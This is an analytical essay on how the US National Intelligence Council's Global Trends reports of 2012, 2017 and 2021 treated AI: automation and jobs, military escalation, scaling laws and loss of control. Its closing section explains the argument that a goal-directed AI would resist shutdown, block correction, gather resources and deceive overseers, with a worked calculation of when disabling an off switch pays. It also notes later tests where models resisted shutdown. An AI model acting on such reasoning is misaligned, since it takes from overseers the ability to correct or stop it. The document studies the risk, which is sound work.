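None of the three numbers is a forecast of unemployment. In the invented economy, the 40 bookkeepers who see clients do a total of 560 hours of client work a week, enough for 14 full-time jobs. If their employers hand all the records to machines, combine the remaining work into full-time jobs and find no new customers, 36 of the 50 bookkeepers lose their jobs, although machines could do only 10 of the original jobs entirely. If cheaper bookkeeping attracts many new clients, perhaps nobody loses a job. Something like this happened with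 bank tellers, whom Chui and colleagues also mention. The economist David Autor writes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch, but banks then opened more branches, and the total number of tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010.

The 45 percent figure is thus compatible with both of the NIC's passages. It supports the view that automation would change a very large number of jobs, including white-collar ones, but gives much less support to the idea that those jobs would disappear.

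### The White House report of December 2016

A few weeks before the NIC published its report, the Executive Office of the President released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). It put the share of jobs threatened over the next decade or so at 9 to 47 percent, without choosing between the estimates. For comparison, it noted that about 6 percent of US jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, while slightly more appear elsewhere. It suggested that an economy used to this much turnover could also cope with a good deal of automation, unless the losses came very quickly or fell on people who could not easily change occupation.

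They expected the losses to fall mainly on the low-paid. Using the Oxford probabilities, they calculated that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour but only 4 percent of those paying more than $40. The NIC, by contrast, saw jobs at risk at all levels, and the examples in its annex included financial managers, physicians and senior executives. The disagreement partly reflects the method, since many of an executive's activities may be automatable even if the job as a whole is not.

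The White House was also more cautious than the NIC about drivers. It estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs, and it allowed for some drivers doing more than driving, such as school bus drivers, who also look after children. The NIC had simply written that truck and taxi drivers would no longer be needed.

The White House and the NIC gave similar policy advice. The White House wanted investment in AI, better education and more help for people between jobs. The NIC recommended continuing education along the lines of German apprenticeships, with tax incentives or wage subsidies for companies that took part. Retraining helps when new jobs appear but require different skills, but it would do much less about a lasting fall in the demand for labour, which the NIC assumes in its claim about tax.

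### Robotic weapons and the threshold for war

In 2012 the NIC had treated it as an advantage of military robots that fewer soldiers would have to enter dangerous places. In 2017 it started from the same fact and reached a more worrying conclusion. The NIC argued roughly as follows:

1. Precision weapons and unmanned systems, long a mainstay of the US arsenal, are spreading to other states and to armed groups.
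2. An attacker who uses them puts fewer of its own people at risk.
3. Because an attack costs the attacker fewer lives, the threshold for starting a conflict falls.
4. Once both sides have long-range precision weapons, each has an incentive to strike before the other destroys its weapons or the satellites that guide them.
5. Faster and more automated weapons also leave less time to respond, which makes it harder to predict how a crisis will escalate.

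The incentive to strike first would exist with piloted bombers too, because it comes from the weapons' range, accuracy and vulnerability on the ground. Robotics mainly affects the attacker's casualties and the speed of events.

The claim that remote weapons lower the threshold for conflict assumes that fear of losing soldiers is an important reason governments hold back. This is plausible for a democracy considering a raid on a weak opponent. It is less convincing between strong states, where leaders must also fear retaliation against their cities, power grids and trade, which remote weapons also make easier. The NIC expected nuclear deterrence and economic ties to keep restraining the major powers, and predicted that conflicts would be more costly but less decisive.

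Unmanned weapons can also make it easier to stop a conflict from escalating. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The case also supports the opposite argument, since the United States might have been slower to send a crewed plane so close to Iran.

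The NIC was more confident in the main report than in the annex. In the main report, it states that robotic and other remote weapons, together with cyber attacks, lower the threshold for starting a conflict. In the annex, it states only that the spread of armed drones and "truly autonomous weapon systems" "potentially" lowers it, which is easier to defend. The annex also adds the possibility of swarms, in which an attacker overwhelms defences by sending many unmanned vehicles at once.

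The NIC also expected terrorists and insurgents to combine commercial parts, such as sensors, processors and autonomous control systems, into tailored weapons and "intelligent" roadside bombs. It had warned about terrorists with civilian drones in 2012, but now it expected some of the weapons to guide themselves. In a passage on ageing societies, it predicted that a shortage of young recruits would push more governments to consider smaller armed forces that relied more on technology. That would give them a reason to buy robots even if they were not worried about casualties.

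### AI in the scenarios and imagined headlines

AI had no part in the four scenarios of 2012. In 2017 it affects the course of events in two out of three.

Islands is a story about a world in which countries turn inward, told by an economist looking back over the twenty years since the 2008 financial crisis. AI and automation have disrupted more industries than economists expected, and displaced workers have become a political force strong enough to make some governments leave trade agreements. Politicians thus respond to job losses from automation by restricting trade. Later, people find that they often get the best results by working with machines, which begins to reverse the job losses, and AI makes basic medical care cheaper. In the story, the NIC's fears about automation from the main report come true for some years, and then its optimism from the annex does.

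In the Orbits scenario, the great powers compete for spheres of influence. A Chinese autonomous underwater vehicle collides with a Japanese coast guard ship near the disputed Senkaku islands, and the two countries narrowly avoid a wider conflict. Then, in 2028, India and Pakistan abandon a water treaty, bombs explode in New Delhi, and both sides mobilise while cyber attacks make it hard to tell what is happening. AI systems that advise military leaders misread deterrent signals as aggression. The crisis ends in the first use of a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945.

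This is the most interesting idea about AI in the scenarios, and a realistic kind of failure. An army that goes on alert to discourage an attack looks much like one that is about to attack. Human analysts have trouble telling the two apart, and a system that learns from examples would have very few nuclear crises to learn from. The people in the story still make the decision, but on bad advice. The NIC's chapter on conflict discusses automated weapons at some length but not AI that advises commanders, so the idea appears only in the fiction. None of the scenarios takes up the NIC's brief remark elsewhere that existential risks from AI are real.

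The Communities scenario, in which cities, companies and charities take over much of the work of national governments, does not mention AI. In this scenario, information technology connects these groups, and some regimes use it to identify and silence dissidents.

The NIC also scattered six imagined news stories through the main report:

- 2018: a hacker paralyses online commerce
- 2019: China buys a Fijian island for a military base
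- 2019: Mexico bans private drones after drug cartels repeatedly try to assassinate officials with them
- 2021: gig workers riot in London and New York
- 2032: Africa's economy grows faster than Asia's
- 2033: Bangladesh tries to cool the climate by releasing sulphate from an aircraft

None of the stories mentions AI, and only the Mexican one mentions drones. The gig workers are protesting about low pay, insecurity and a lack of benefits, not about machines taking their jobs. In the African story, 3D printing increases local manufacturing and creates jobs for the continent's growing workforce, although the NIC had warned on its summary page that new technology might close off that route.

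## 2021: AI as a general technology and a field of rivalry in Global Trends 2040

In 2017 the National Intelligence Council discussed AI mainly as a threat to jobs. By March 2021 it treated AI as a general technology, useful in medicine, farming and war, and as a field that countries would compete to lead. The *Technology* chapter of the 2021 report includes a section titled "Artificial Intelligence Becoming Mainstream". It fills less than two pages, and most of its sentences use "will" rather than "could".

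### The AI section of the technology chapter

The NIC wrote that by 2040 AI, in combination with other technologies, will benefit almost every aspect of life. Its examples were better health care, safer and more efficient transport, personalised education, better everyday software and larger harvests. The NIC stated this forecast without qualification, but it could hardly fail, because a small benefit in each area would be enough. Including other technologies also makes AI's contribution hard to check. Crop yields, for example, have risen for decades because of fertiliser and plant breeding.

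Under "Industry and Labor Transformed", the NIC expected AI to change almost all industries, creating some fields of work and eliminating others. It thought many people would work in teams with machines and recommended education and retraining to limit unemployment.

Under "Data Will Be King", the NIC wrote that organisations dependent on AI will need massive quantities of data, giving an advantage to those already investing in ways to collect, classify and store it. Unlike in 2012, the NIC recognised that AI systems learn from data.

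The NIC expected people to give up more personal information to use applications, and tracking to become ubiquitous. It thought authoritarian governments were likely to use the data to monitor and even control their populations. Companies and other organisations would be able to use deepfakes, convincing fake videos or recordings made with AI, to improve their marketing or promote a story. The NIC also warned that people might manipulate data to skew an AI system's output. For instance, an attacker who slips wrongly labelled pictures into a training set might teach a system to overlook a certain type of vehicle.

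The passage on ethics discusses how far people will remain involved in decisions and how opaque AI's decisions are. An engineer can look up every number that a neural network learned in training and still not know why it rejected a loan application. The NIC thought this opacity made bias, discrimination and unexpected outcomes more likely. It also thought that international cooperation on AI with "transparent and clear decisionmaking processes" might improve trust, but did not mention that nobody yet knew how to make a large network transparent in this sense.

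The NIC expected AI to give "strong advantages" to countries that build it into their armed forces, by improving existing weapons, defences and security systems. It also expected techniques for confusing an enemy's AI, some of which researchers had already demonstrated. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image-recognition program classified it as a speed limit sign, though a human driver would have recognised it at once. Relying on AI to identify targets therefore gives an army a new weakness.

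### From antilock brakes to AGI

The section includes a graph of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060. The NIC marked six technologies on it as narrow AI: antilock brakes, aircraft autopilots, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. It placed AGI above narrow AI, with the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

The graph's vertical axis has no units, and it is hard to think of any that would fit. Antilock brakes release a wheel when a sensor detects that it is about to lock, which hardly meets the NIC's definition of AI as cognition and creative problem solving. The axis also combines how well a system performs with how many things it can do, and these can differ widely. AlphaGo, for example, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. A spam filter could improve indefinitely without coming any closer to AGI, so the graph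 gives no reason to expect progress in narrow systems to lead there.

The NIC extended the time axis twenty years past the report's horizon and gave no date for AGI. This was honest, given how much experts disagreed. But "unclear" is even less informative than "could". An official planning for 2040 cannot tell from it whether the NIC thought AGI had a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-3 chance of arriving by then.

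### Automation and employment

In the economics chapter, the NIC cited unnamed studies estimating that automation could eliminate 9 percent of existing jobs and radically change about a third in the next 15 to 20 years. The 9 percent matches the estimate by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, which was not a forecast of job losses. The rest resembles a statement in the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2019* that 32 percent of jobs were likely to change radically within 15 to 20 years. However, the OECD put the share of jobs that could disappear at 14 percent. The NIC may have combined the lower figure from one study with the time span from another.

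The only source it named was the World Economic Forum, which the NIC said had estimated that by 2025 automation "will have created" 97 million jobs and displaced 85 million. In its *Future of Jobs Report 2020*, the Forum had written only that these jobs "may" appear and disappear. It based the numbers largely on a survey of employers' expectations, and they covered only 26 economies. The net gain of 12 million is also small compared with the two uncertain estimates behind it, and would disappear if losses were 15 percent higher than the Forum estimated.

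The NIC judged that new technologies were "likely" to create more jobs than they destroyed over the next twenty years, because earlier technologies had done so. On the ODNI's scale, "likely" leaves a chance of between one in five and nearly one in two that they would not.

In a box headed "Could 2040 Be Jobless?", the NIC explained the disagreement between the two views it had left unreconciled in 2017. It said AI would probably lead to more jobs over time, as earlier technologies had, though employment might fall at first if old jobs disappeared faster than new ones appeared. But some economists wondered whether machines were improving so rapidly that the losses would persist.

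The NIC wrote that over the previous two decades automation had mostly replaced middle-skill workers such as machine operators, metal workers and office clerks, but that it might now increasingly affect doctors, lawyers, engineers and university teachers. In the chapter on demographics, the NIC was more optimistic about highly skilled people and expected most of them to keep benefiting from new technology at work. Both passages are hedged, so they do not quite contradict each other. For example, a law firm might use software to make its partners more productive while hiring fewer junior lawyers.

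The NIC was most confident about automation's spread in countries with ageing populations. If retirement ages stayed the same, it expected the working-age population to shrink over two decades by 23 percent in South Korea, 19 percent in Japan, 17 percent in southern Europe, 13 percent in Germany and 11 percent in China. It wrote that automation "almost certainly" will spread quickly in these economies as companies look for ways to replace retiring workers or make the remaining ones more productive. In 2012 it had left unclear whether the main problem would be a shortage of jobs or of workers. In 2021 it concluded that this depends on the country. With the same amount of automation, countries with growing workforces, such as those in Africa, would probably see more displaced workers or lower wages than ageing countries such as Japan.

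The NIC also thought AI might reverse the long slowdown in productivity growth. It cited "one study" estimating that AI could add 1.2 percent a year to the world economy if 70 percent of companies adopted some form of it by 2030. These figures match a 2018 McKinsey Global Institute simulation. An extra 1.2 percent a year would make an economy about 13 percent larger after ten years, enough to pay for a good part of the pensions and health care that worried the NIC. The NIC cautioned that the gains would be unequal and might come late, as the gains from electricity had.

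### The United States, China and large companies

The NIC described the race for technological dominance as "inextricably intertwined" with the rivalry between the United States and China. It thought a state-led economy might be better at concentrating resources, including data, on a chosen goal, while an open economy might be more creative, but it did not say which would win. It also thought new technological leaders, or even "hegemonies", might emerge in the 2030s.

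Global Trends 2040 expected AI to bring a first-mover advantage, meaning that whoever starts early stays ahead. For example, the company with the best product could attract the most users, whose data would help it improve the product further. But the NIC also expected new applications to spread rapidly to nearly every region, which would help latecomers catch up. Both can be true if a few countries develop the core technology and the rest adapt it, which seems to be roughly what the NIC had in mind. It wrote that many AI developments would be available worldwide but that countries able to afford AI now had "disproportionate advantages". It added that governments hoping to secure such a lead might restrict trade.

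Surveillance was the most concrete example in Global Trends 2040 of AI as an instrument of foreign policy. According to the NIC, at least 74 countries had adopted AI-enabled surveillance technology by 2018, from both Chinese and Western suppliers. China wanted to export more of it to prop up friendly governments and to gain business, data and influence over them. The NIC also thought propagandists could use AI to tailor messages to large audiences, anticipate how people would react and adjust the messages almost immediately.

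Companies have a larger part in the 2021 report than in the earlier ones. The NIC said that in 2017 "superstar" firms, the largest and most profitable in the world, took about 80 percent of the economic profit among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. It expected big data and machine learning to increase their dominance, and governments to respond by regulating them like public utilities or breaking them up. The NIC also saw a conflict between governments, which want to keep control of sensitive technologies, and companies, which want to sell them worldwide. This was already a practical problem in AI. Private companies had developed the leading systems, so governments had to deal with those companies before they could use or restrict the systems.

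### Faster decisions in war

The NIC warned in the technology chapter that widespread adoption of AI, especially in warfare, increases the risk of "unintended engagement or escalation". An unintended engagement is an attack that no commander intended, such as an automated air defence system firing at an airliner. Escalation may follow if the other side thinks the attack was deliberate.

In the chapter on international relations, the NIC wrote that armed forces are acquiring more and better sensors, which produce more information than their staff can interpret, and that by 2040 many will struggle to work out options for their leaders without AI. It also expected wars between states to escalate faster and with less warning, giving commanders less time to respond and more reason to delegate or automate decisions. The added speed makes a miscalculation more likely to lead to full-scale war.

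The NIC also thought that countries able to shorten or automate decisions would probably have an advantage in future conflicts. Rivals therefore have a reason to automate, even if they would all be safer without it. Arms control agreements are the usual remedy, but the NIC expected governments to have trouble reaching one because they define AI differently, the same software has civilian and military uses, and armies depend on commercial suppliers. It thought a frightening crisis might eventually persuade governments to agree.

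The 2017 report raised the idea that AI advisers could worsen a crisis only in a fictional story about India and Pakistan. The 2021 report lists "AI decisionmaking" among the factors that make war between major powers more likely. The factors that make it less likely include nuclear deterrence and leaders' fear of the consequences.

On terrorism, the NIC thought that most attackers would keep using guns and improvised bombs, but that AI-guided delivery vehicles could let a single terrorist hit dozens of targets in one attack.

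### AI in the five scenarios

The 2021 report has five scenarios for 2040, and the NIC named AI in two of them:

- Renaissance of Democracies: the United States and its allies coordinate research on AI, biotechnology and other fields. The resulting advances set off an economic boom, and by the mid-2030s these countries lead in AI and several other technologies.
- A World Adrift: countries ignore international rules, the West stagnates and China gains influence, partly by helping other governments with surveillance. The NIC did not mention AI.
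- Competitive Coexistence: China and the United States trade with each other while competing for technological dominance. AI is again absent by name.
- Separate Silos: the world splits into economic blocs. Advances in AI, energy technology and 3D printing help make the blocs viable, but consumer prices rise sharply.
- Tragedy and Mobilization: a global famine leads to a worldwide movement for environmental reform. AI has no part in it.

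None of the scenarios depends on a breakthrough in AI. Renaissance of Democracies comes closest, since technology causes the boom, but AI is only one of the technologies listed, and the story would work just as well with biotechnology alone. The NIC derived the scenarios from three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. It did not ask how fast technology advances, so it had no reason to write one scenario with rapid progress in AI and another without.

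The 2021 scenarios are less adventurous about AI than those of 2017, in which it put people out of work and helped cause a nuclear attack. None of the five 2021 scenarios includes automated escalation, a danger the NIC took seriously in its chapter on international relations, or an AI system that people cannot control.

### What was public by March 2021

The NIC could have taken account of three results from 2020 that are relevant to its report, since the report includes a count of COVID-19 deaths from early 2021 and polling from that January.

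In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and measured each model's loss. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. They found that it falls along a power law as the model gets larger:

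L(N) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, known as parameters. The same kind of formula, with different constants, describes the effect of more training data and of more computing power:

| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% |
| Computing power | 0.050 | 11% |

The formulas for model size and data apply only when nothing else limits the model's performance. The formula for computing power assumes that developers divide it sensibly between a larger model and longer training. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest that Kaplan's team trained, the model-size formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which means the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 10 percent. With 15 billion parameters, the loss is about 1.93 and the probability is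 a little over 14 percent.

These gains are modest for a tenfold increase, and halving the loss through computing power alone would take about a million times as much. But the gains were predictable. Before spending the money to build a much larger model, a company could use the formulas to estimate how well it would predict text, though not what else it would be able to do.

In May 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The loss continued to fall roughly as earlier research had predicted. GPT-3 could also perform tasks it had not been specifically trained for. A user could type in a few examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern with a new sentence. In OpenAI's tests, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right. People whom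 OpenAI asked to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3 from real ones were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It competed in a contest that uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins it scored 87, whereas the best program two years earlier had scored below 60.

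AlphaFold 2, a narrow AI system in the NIC's sense, supported the NIC's statement about AI and biotechnology together enabling rapid breakthroughs. The NIC began that statement with "By 2040", but AlphaFold 2, a major example, was already four months old when the report was published.

GPT-3 was neither narrow AI nor AGI, so it would have had no obvious place on the NIC's graph. *Global Trends 2040* does not mention language models. This omission is harder to excuse than overlooking AlexNet in 2012, because GPT-3 had been in the general news. In September 2020 *The Guardian* printed an opinion article that its editors had assembled from GPT-3's output.

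On the other hand, GPT-3 made up facts and contradicted itself in longer texts, and nobody could be sure it would become a useful product. A report about the next twenty years also does not have to list current systems. The NIC's warnings about lawyers, engineers and tailored propaganda apply to language models even though it did not name them.

Its treatment of computing power is a more serious weakness. The NIC mentioned "computing capability" once in the AI section, among several things whose growth makes AI possible, and never as a resource that might be scarce. It listed the core elements of technological supremacy as talent, knowledge and markets. Yet computing power limited GPT-3 more than data did. OpenAI had collected about 500 billion tokens of text, much of it from the public web, but trained the model on only 300 billion. The training took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations,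 which would have taken a single chip performing 28 trillion operations a second more than 300 years.

"Data Will Be King" was therefore only partly right. Data from cameras and phones help governments recognise faces and companies target advertisements, but they are much less useful for training a language model, which requires text and a very large number of advanced chips. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that Kaplan's team had underestimated the value of additional text, which makes the NIC's emphasis on data look somewhat better, but chips remained essential.

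The NIC could have learned this without studying the technical papers. One of the experts it thanked for contributions and reviews was Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In August 2020 the centre published Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which names computing power as one of AI's three inputs, alongside data and algorithms.

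### AI in the three reports compared

| | 2012 report | 2017 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | A possible remedy for too much data | A force that may change industries faster than economies can adjust | A general technology that will transform almost all industries, and a source of national power |
| Workers at risk | Low- and semi-skilled factory workers | Workers at all income levels, including white-collar staff | Middle-skill workers, and increasingly doctors, lawyers, engineers and academics, though new jobs are likely to outnumber lost ones |
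| Military use | Robots and drones that keep soldiers out of danger | Remote and autonomous weapons that make it easier to start a conflict | AI in weapons, defences and command, with faster decisions and more risk of unintended escalation |

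## What the reports said about AI beyond human control

The NIC wrote nothing about people losing control of AI in the 2012 report's technology chapter, black swans or scenarios. It came close to the subject in two sentences of the 2017 report and named it in two words in 2021. It wrote much more about other ways AI could do harm, and those passages are easy to mistake for warnings about loss of control.

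### Four kinds of risk

One way to tell the risks apart is to ask what would happen if someone tried to switch the system off.

- **Accident:** the system does something nobody wanted, as when a driverless car fails to recognise a pedestrian. The operator wants to switch it off and can, though perhaps too late for the victim.
- **Misuse:** the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to cause harm. The switch works, but the person holding it has no wish to use it.
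- **Escalation between states:** each side could switch off its own weapons or warning systems, but neither dares to go first.
- **Loss of control:** people try to correct, restrain or shut down the system and fail.

One kind of loss of control can lead to another. An accident with an automated weapon might start an escalation, and a mistake in a system's design might go unnoticed until people can no longer correct it. But the remedies differ. A government can order a manufacturer to recall a faulty car because the car cannot prevent the recall, but the same remedy may not work on a system that people can no longer correct.

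### What the NIC wrote

In 2012 the National Intelligence Council asked whether autonomous vehicles could operate safely and reliably, especially in or above populated areas. It noted that most regulators greatly restricted drones in civilian airspace, and that the self-driving cars on public roads at the time relied on an attentive driver who could take over at any moment. These concerns are about accidents, and the remedy is human control. The NIC also thought that enthusiasts might build robots with "potentially dangerous capabilities" from commercially available parts, a concern closer to misuse than to accidents.

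The NIC's Nonstate World scenario describes a near loss of control over a virus rather than AI. An amateur's experiments almost release the deadly pathogen, and the panic leads many countries to tighten their regulations.

In the first of the two sentences from 2017, the National Intelligence Council wrote that some new technologies carry real existential risks, and it singled out AI, genome editing and synthetic biology. The sentence ends a paragraph on how new technologies would disrupt work, health care, energy and transport, and the next paragraph is about software and jobs.

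The NIC called such risks "real" but did not estimate their likelihood or say how AI might cause a catastrophe. It partly explained the danger from biology a few pages later, writing that the spread of biotechnology would make it easier for new actors to acquire weapons of mass destruction. It wrote nothing comparable about AI, so readers cannot tell whether it was thinking of a terrorist, a faulty control system or a machine that nobody could stop.

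In the second sentence, on the following page, the NIC wrote that without regulatory standards AI is "likely to be inherently dangerous to humans", even if it is less capable than the human intellect. This is a strong claim, because the NIC wrote "likely" rather than "could" and the danger does not depend on anyone building AGI. "Inherently" suggests that the danger comes from the technology itself and not only from malicious users. But the sentence also mentions privacy and the interests of states, and in the next one the NIC warned that robots built to different standards may not work together. The NIC seems to have been thinking of product standards like those for cars and aircraft, so the passage is best read as a warning about accidents. The NIC called such standards a near-term imperative and admitted that few organisations had the expertise to assess the new technologies.

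The 2017 scenarios do not reflect either sentence. In the Orbits scenario, AI advisers misread signals and contribute to an escalation, but the leaders could have ignored their advice.

The dangers that the National Intelligence Council described in 2021 were again mostly accidents, misuse and escalation. On the last page of the technology chapter, however, it listed "runaway AI" as an existential risk, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It called these risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning anthropogenic, or caused by people. "Runaway" almost certainly refers to loss of control, but the NIC did not explain the term or discuss a system that resists correction anywhere in the chapter.

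The NIC described the events on this list as unlikely but very damaging, and recommended planning for them in advance to gain "some resilience to exogenous shocks". This advice is more useful for a pandemic, after which the survivors can rebuild, than for an AI system that people cannot stop, because they would have to regain control before they could recover. Runaway AI also would not come from outside, as an exogenous shock does, because some company or government would have built it. Earlier in the chapter, the NIC wrote that countries trying to catch up may have to choose technologies before they fully understand the consequences. It worried that they would waste money on dead ends, but did not connect their hurry with safety.

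| Report | Passage | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Autonomous vehicles may be unsafe in populated areas | Accident |
| 2012 | Terrorists may use civilian drones | Misuse |
| 2017 | AI without standards is likely to be dangerous | Mainly accident |
| 2017 | AI advisers misread signals in a nuclear crisis | Accident leading to escalation |
| 2017 | Existential risks from AI are real | Not specified |
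| 2021 | Opaque systems may produce unexpected outcomes | Accident |
| 2021 | Authoritarian governments may use data to control people | Misuse |
| 2021 | Military AI may cause unintended engagements and escalation | Accident and escalation |
| 2021 | "Runaway AI" | Loss of control, named only |

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

The NIC could have drawn on an argument that began almost half a century before the first of these reports. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine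 would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument is about how fast machines might improve, and it gives no reason why one should be anything but docile. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, supplied a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). It runs roughly as follows:

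1. A system has a goal and chooses the actions that make success most likely.
2. For almost any goal, a system that someone has switched off makes no further progress. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to value its own existence.
3. If people change its goal, its future actions will serve the new goal instead of the present one. It therefore has a reason to prevent correction.
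4. Energy, money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire more of them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard adds that this includes taking them from people.
5. People can switch the system off, change its goal and compete with it for resources. It therefore has a reason to deceive them or put itself beyond their reach.

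Bostrom calls self-preservation and the acquisition of resources instrumental goals, because the system pursues them only as means to other goals. The argument doesn't depend on the system being malicious, conscious or afraid of death. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark treats shutdown simply as "the ultimate hardware degradation".

Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of completing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 30 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, if it leaves the switch alone, but would be 90 percent if it could disable the switch without risk.

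Now suppose an attempt to disable the switch may fail, in which case the operators would shut the system down at once. If the attempt works with probability *q*, the chance of completing the task is 0.9*q*, which is higher than 63 percent only if *q* is above 70 percent. A weak system would therefore leave the switch alone, while a more capable one with the same goal would try to disable it, so good behaviour by early systems is poor evidence of how later ones will behave. The calculation is the same for any task.

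Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Bostrom uses it to answer the objection that a highly intelligent machine would recognise a foolish goal and abandon it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an AI built to compute the decimals of π. Greater intelligence would make it better at computing them, but would not make it prefer art or human happiness. Its developers would have to build in any concern for people.

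One better objection is that the argument applies only to a system that pursues goals in the wider world and understands that people can stop it. AlphaGo was built to win at Go, but it processed only the state of the board, and no move could prevent someone from unplugging it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has also questioned how general the argument is. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found only that an agent with randomly picked desires leans towards preserving those desires and keeping its options open. He would not give better than even odds that it acts to promote its own survival. Developers do not pick goals at random, however, so real systems could be safer or more dangerous than the agent he considered.

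*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) acknowledges that for many years nobody knew whether real AI systems would resist shutdown. Tests in which working models did so came only after the last of the three reports, so the NIC's analysts would have had the argument but no actual case to go on.

By 2015 some of the people building AI were taking the problem seriously. In January of that year the Future of Life Institute, a charity Tegmark had helped found, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, from the AlexNet team, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The letter is mild and does not mention extinction, but a longer document published with it lists control as a research problem separate from security against attackers. The control problem is how people could correct a badly built system after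 it has started to operate.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, presented the argument to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought the problem came from giving machines fixed objectives, and he summed up the second step above as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to find out.

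A robot of this kind can benefit from having an off switch. Suppose it estimates that a planned action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. Going ahead without asking is worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. If the robot announces its plan and lets the owner switch it off, the owner will permit the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −10, so the average is +5. This advantage shrinks if the owner makes mistakes, and disappears if the robot becomes certain that its own judgment is right. Russell proposed a direction for research and did not claim to have a finished design.

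Good's and Omohundro's work was available when the NIC was preparing the 2012 report. Bostrom's book and the open letter appeared during preparation of the 2017 report or shortly before, and Russell's book came out well over a year before the 2021 report.

### The White House view in October 2016

Three months before the 2017 report came out, the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The document describes how an intelligence explosion might leave people unable to understand or control machines, and mentions human extinction as the worst outcome. But it concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

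The council accepted that prudence required some attention to harmful superintelligence, but did not want this to be the main driver of policy. It believed that AGI was at least decades away, and the covering letter called it "very unlikely" within twenty years. It also thought the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term ones.

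The claim about timing was less certain than it sounded. The National Science and Technology Council attributed it to a consensus among private-sector experts, but a footnote gives a range of expert estimates from 2030 to centuries away. Elsewhere the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The council had reason to distrust such estimates, because forecasters since the 1950s had been predicting AGI within twenty years. That poor record is a reason to be uncertain about the date, but it does not by itself show that AGI is far off.

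The claim about policy is harder to accept. Better security and more safety research would help in either case. But a government that believed people might lose control of AI would also want to know, before a powerful system went into use, whether its developers could shut it down. It might want the authority to delay the system if they could not. Neither measure would be a priority for a government worried only about privacy and faulty cars.

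The council had also asked the public for comments and received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on keeping advanced AI under control, highlighted the responses about safety in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Hibbard, in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, welcomed the White House's interest but thought that its low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on transparency. He expected that the most intelligent systems would eventually use languages people could not understand, which would exclude people from the most important policy discussions.

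The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to which the NIC belongs, and the CIA both had seats on the subcommittee that developed the White House document. This does not prove that the NIC's analysts read the document, but they had easy access to its reasoning. If they did follow it, they applied reasoning meant for current policy to a report on the two decades to 2035, in which a danger too remote to affect this year's budget could still belong.

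### Why the NIC wrote so little

The NIC did not explain in the reports why it gave the subject so little space. Any explanation is therefore partly inference, although the documents show how the NIC worked.

The absence of AI beyond human control from the scenarios is the easiest part to explain. In 2012 the National Intelligence Council wrote that the future results from the interplay of trends, uncertain factors and "above all human agency". It built the 2017 scenarios around how national governments, regional powers and local or private groups might respond to instability, and the 2021 scenarios around similar questions. In scenarios planned this way, people make the decisive choices. This method probably left little room for a machine acting against everyone's wishes, but it did not rule one out, because companies and governments would first have to choose whether to build such a system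 and how carefully to test it.

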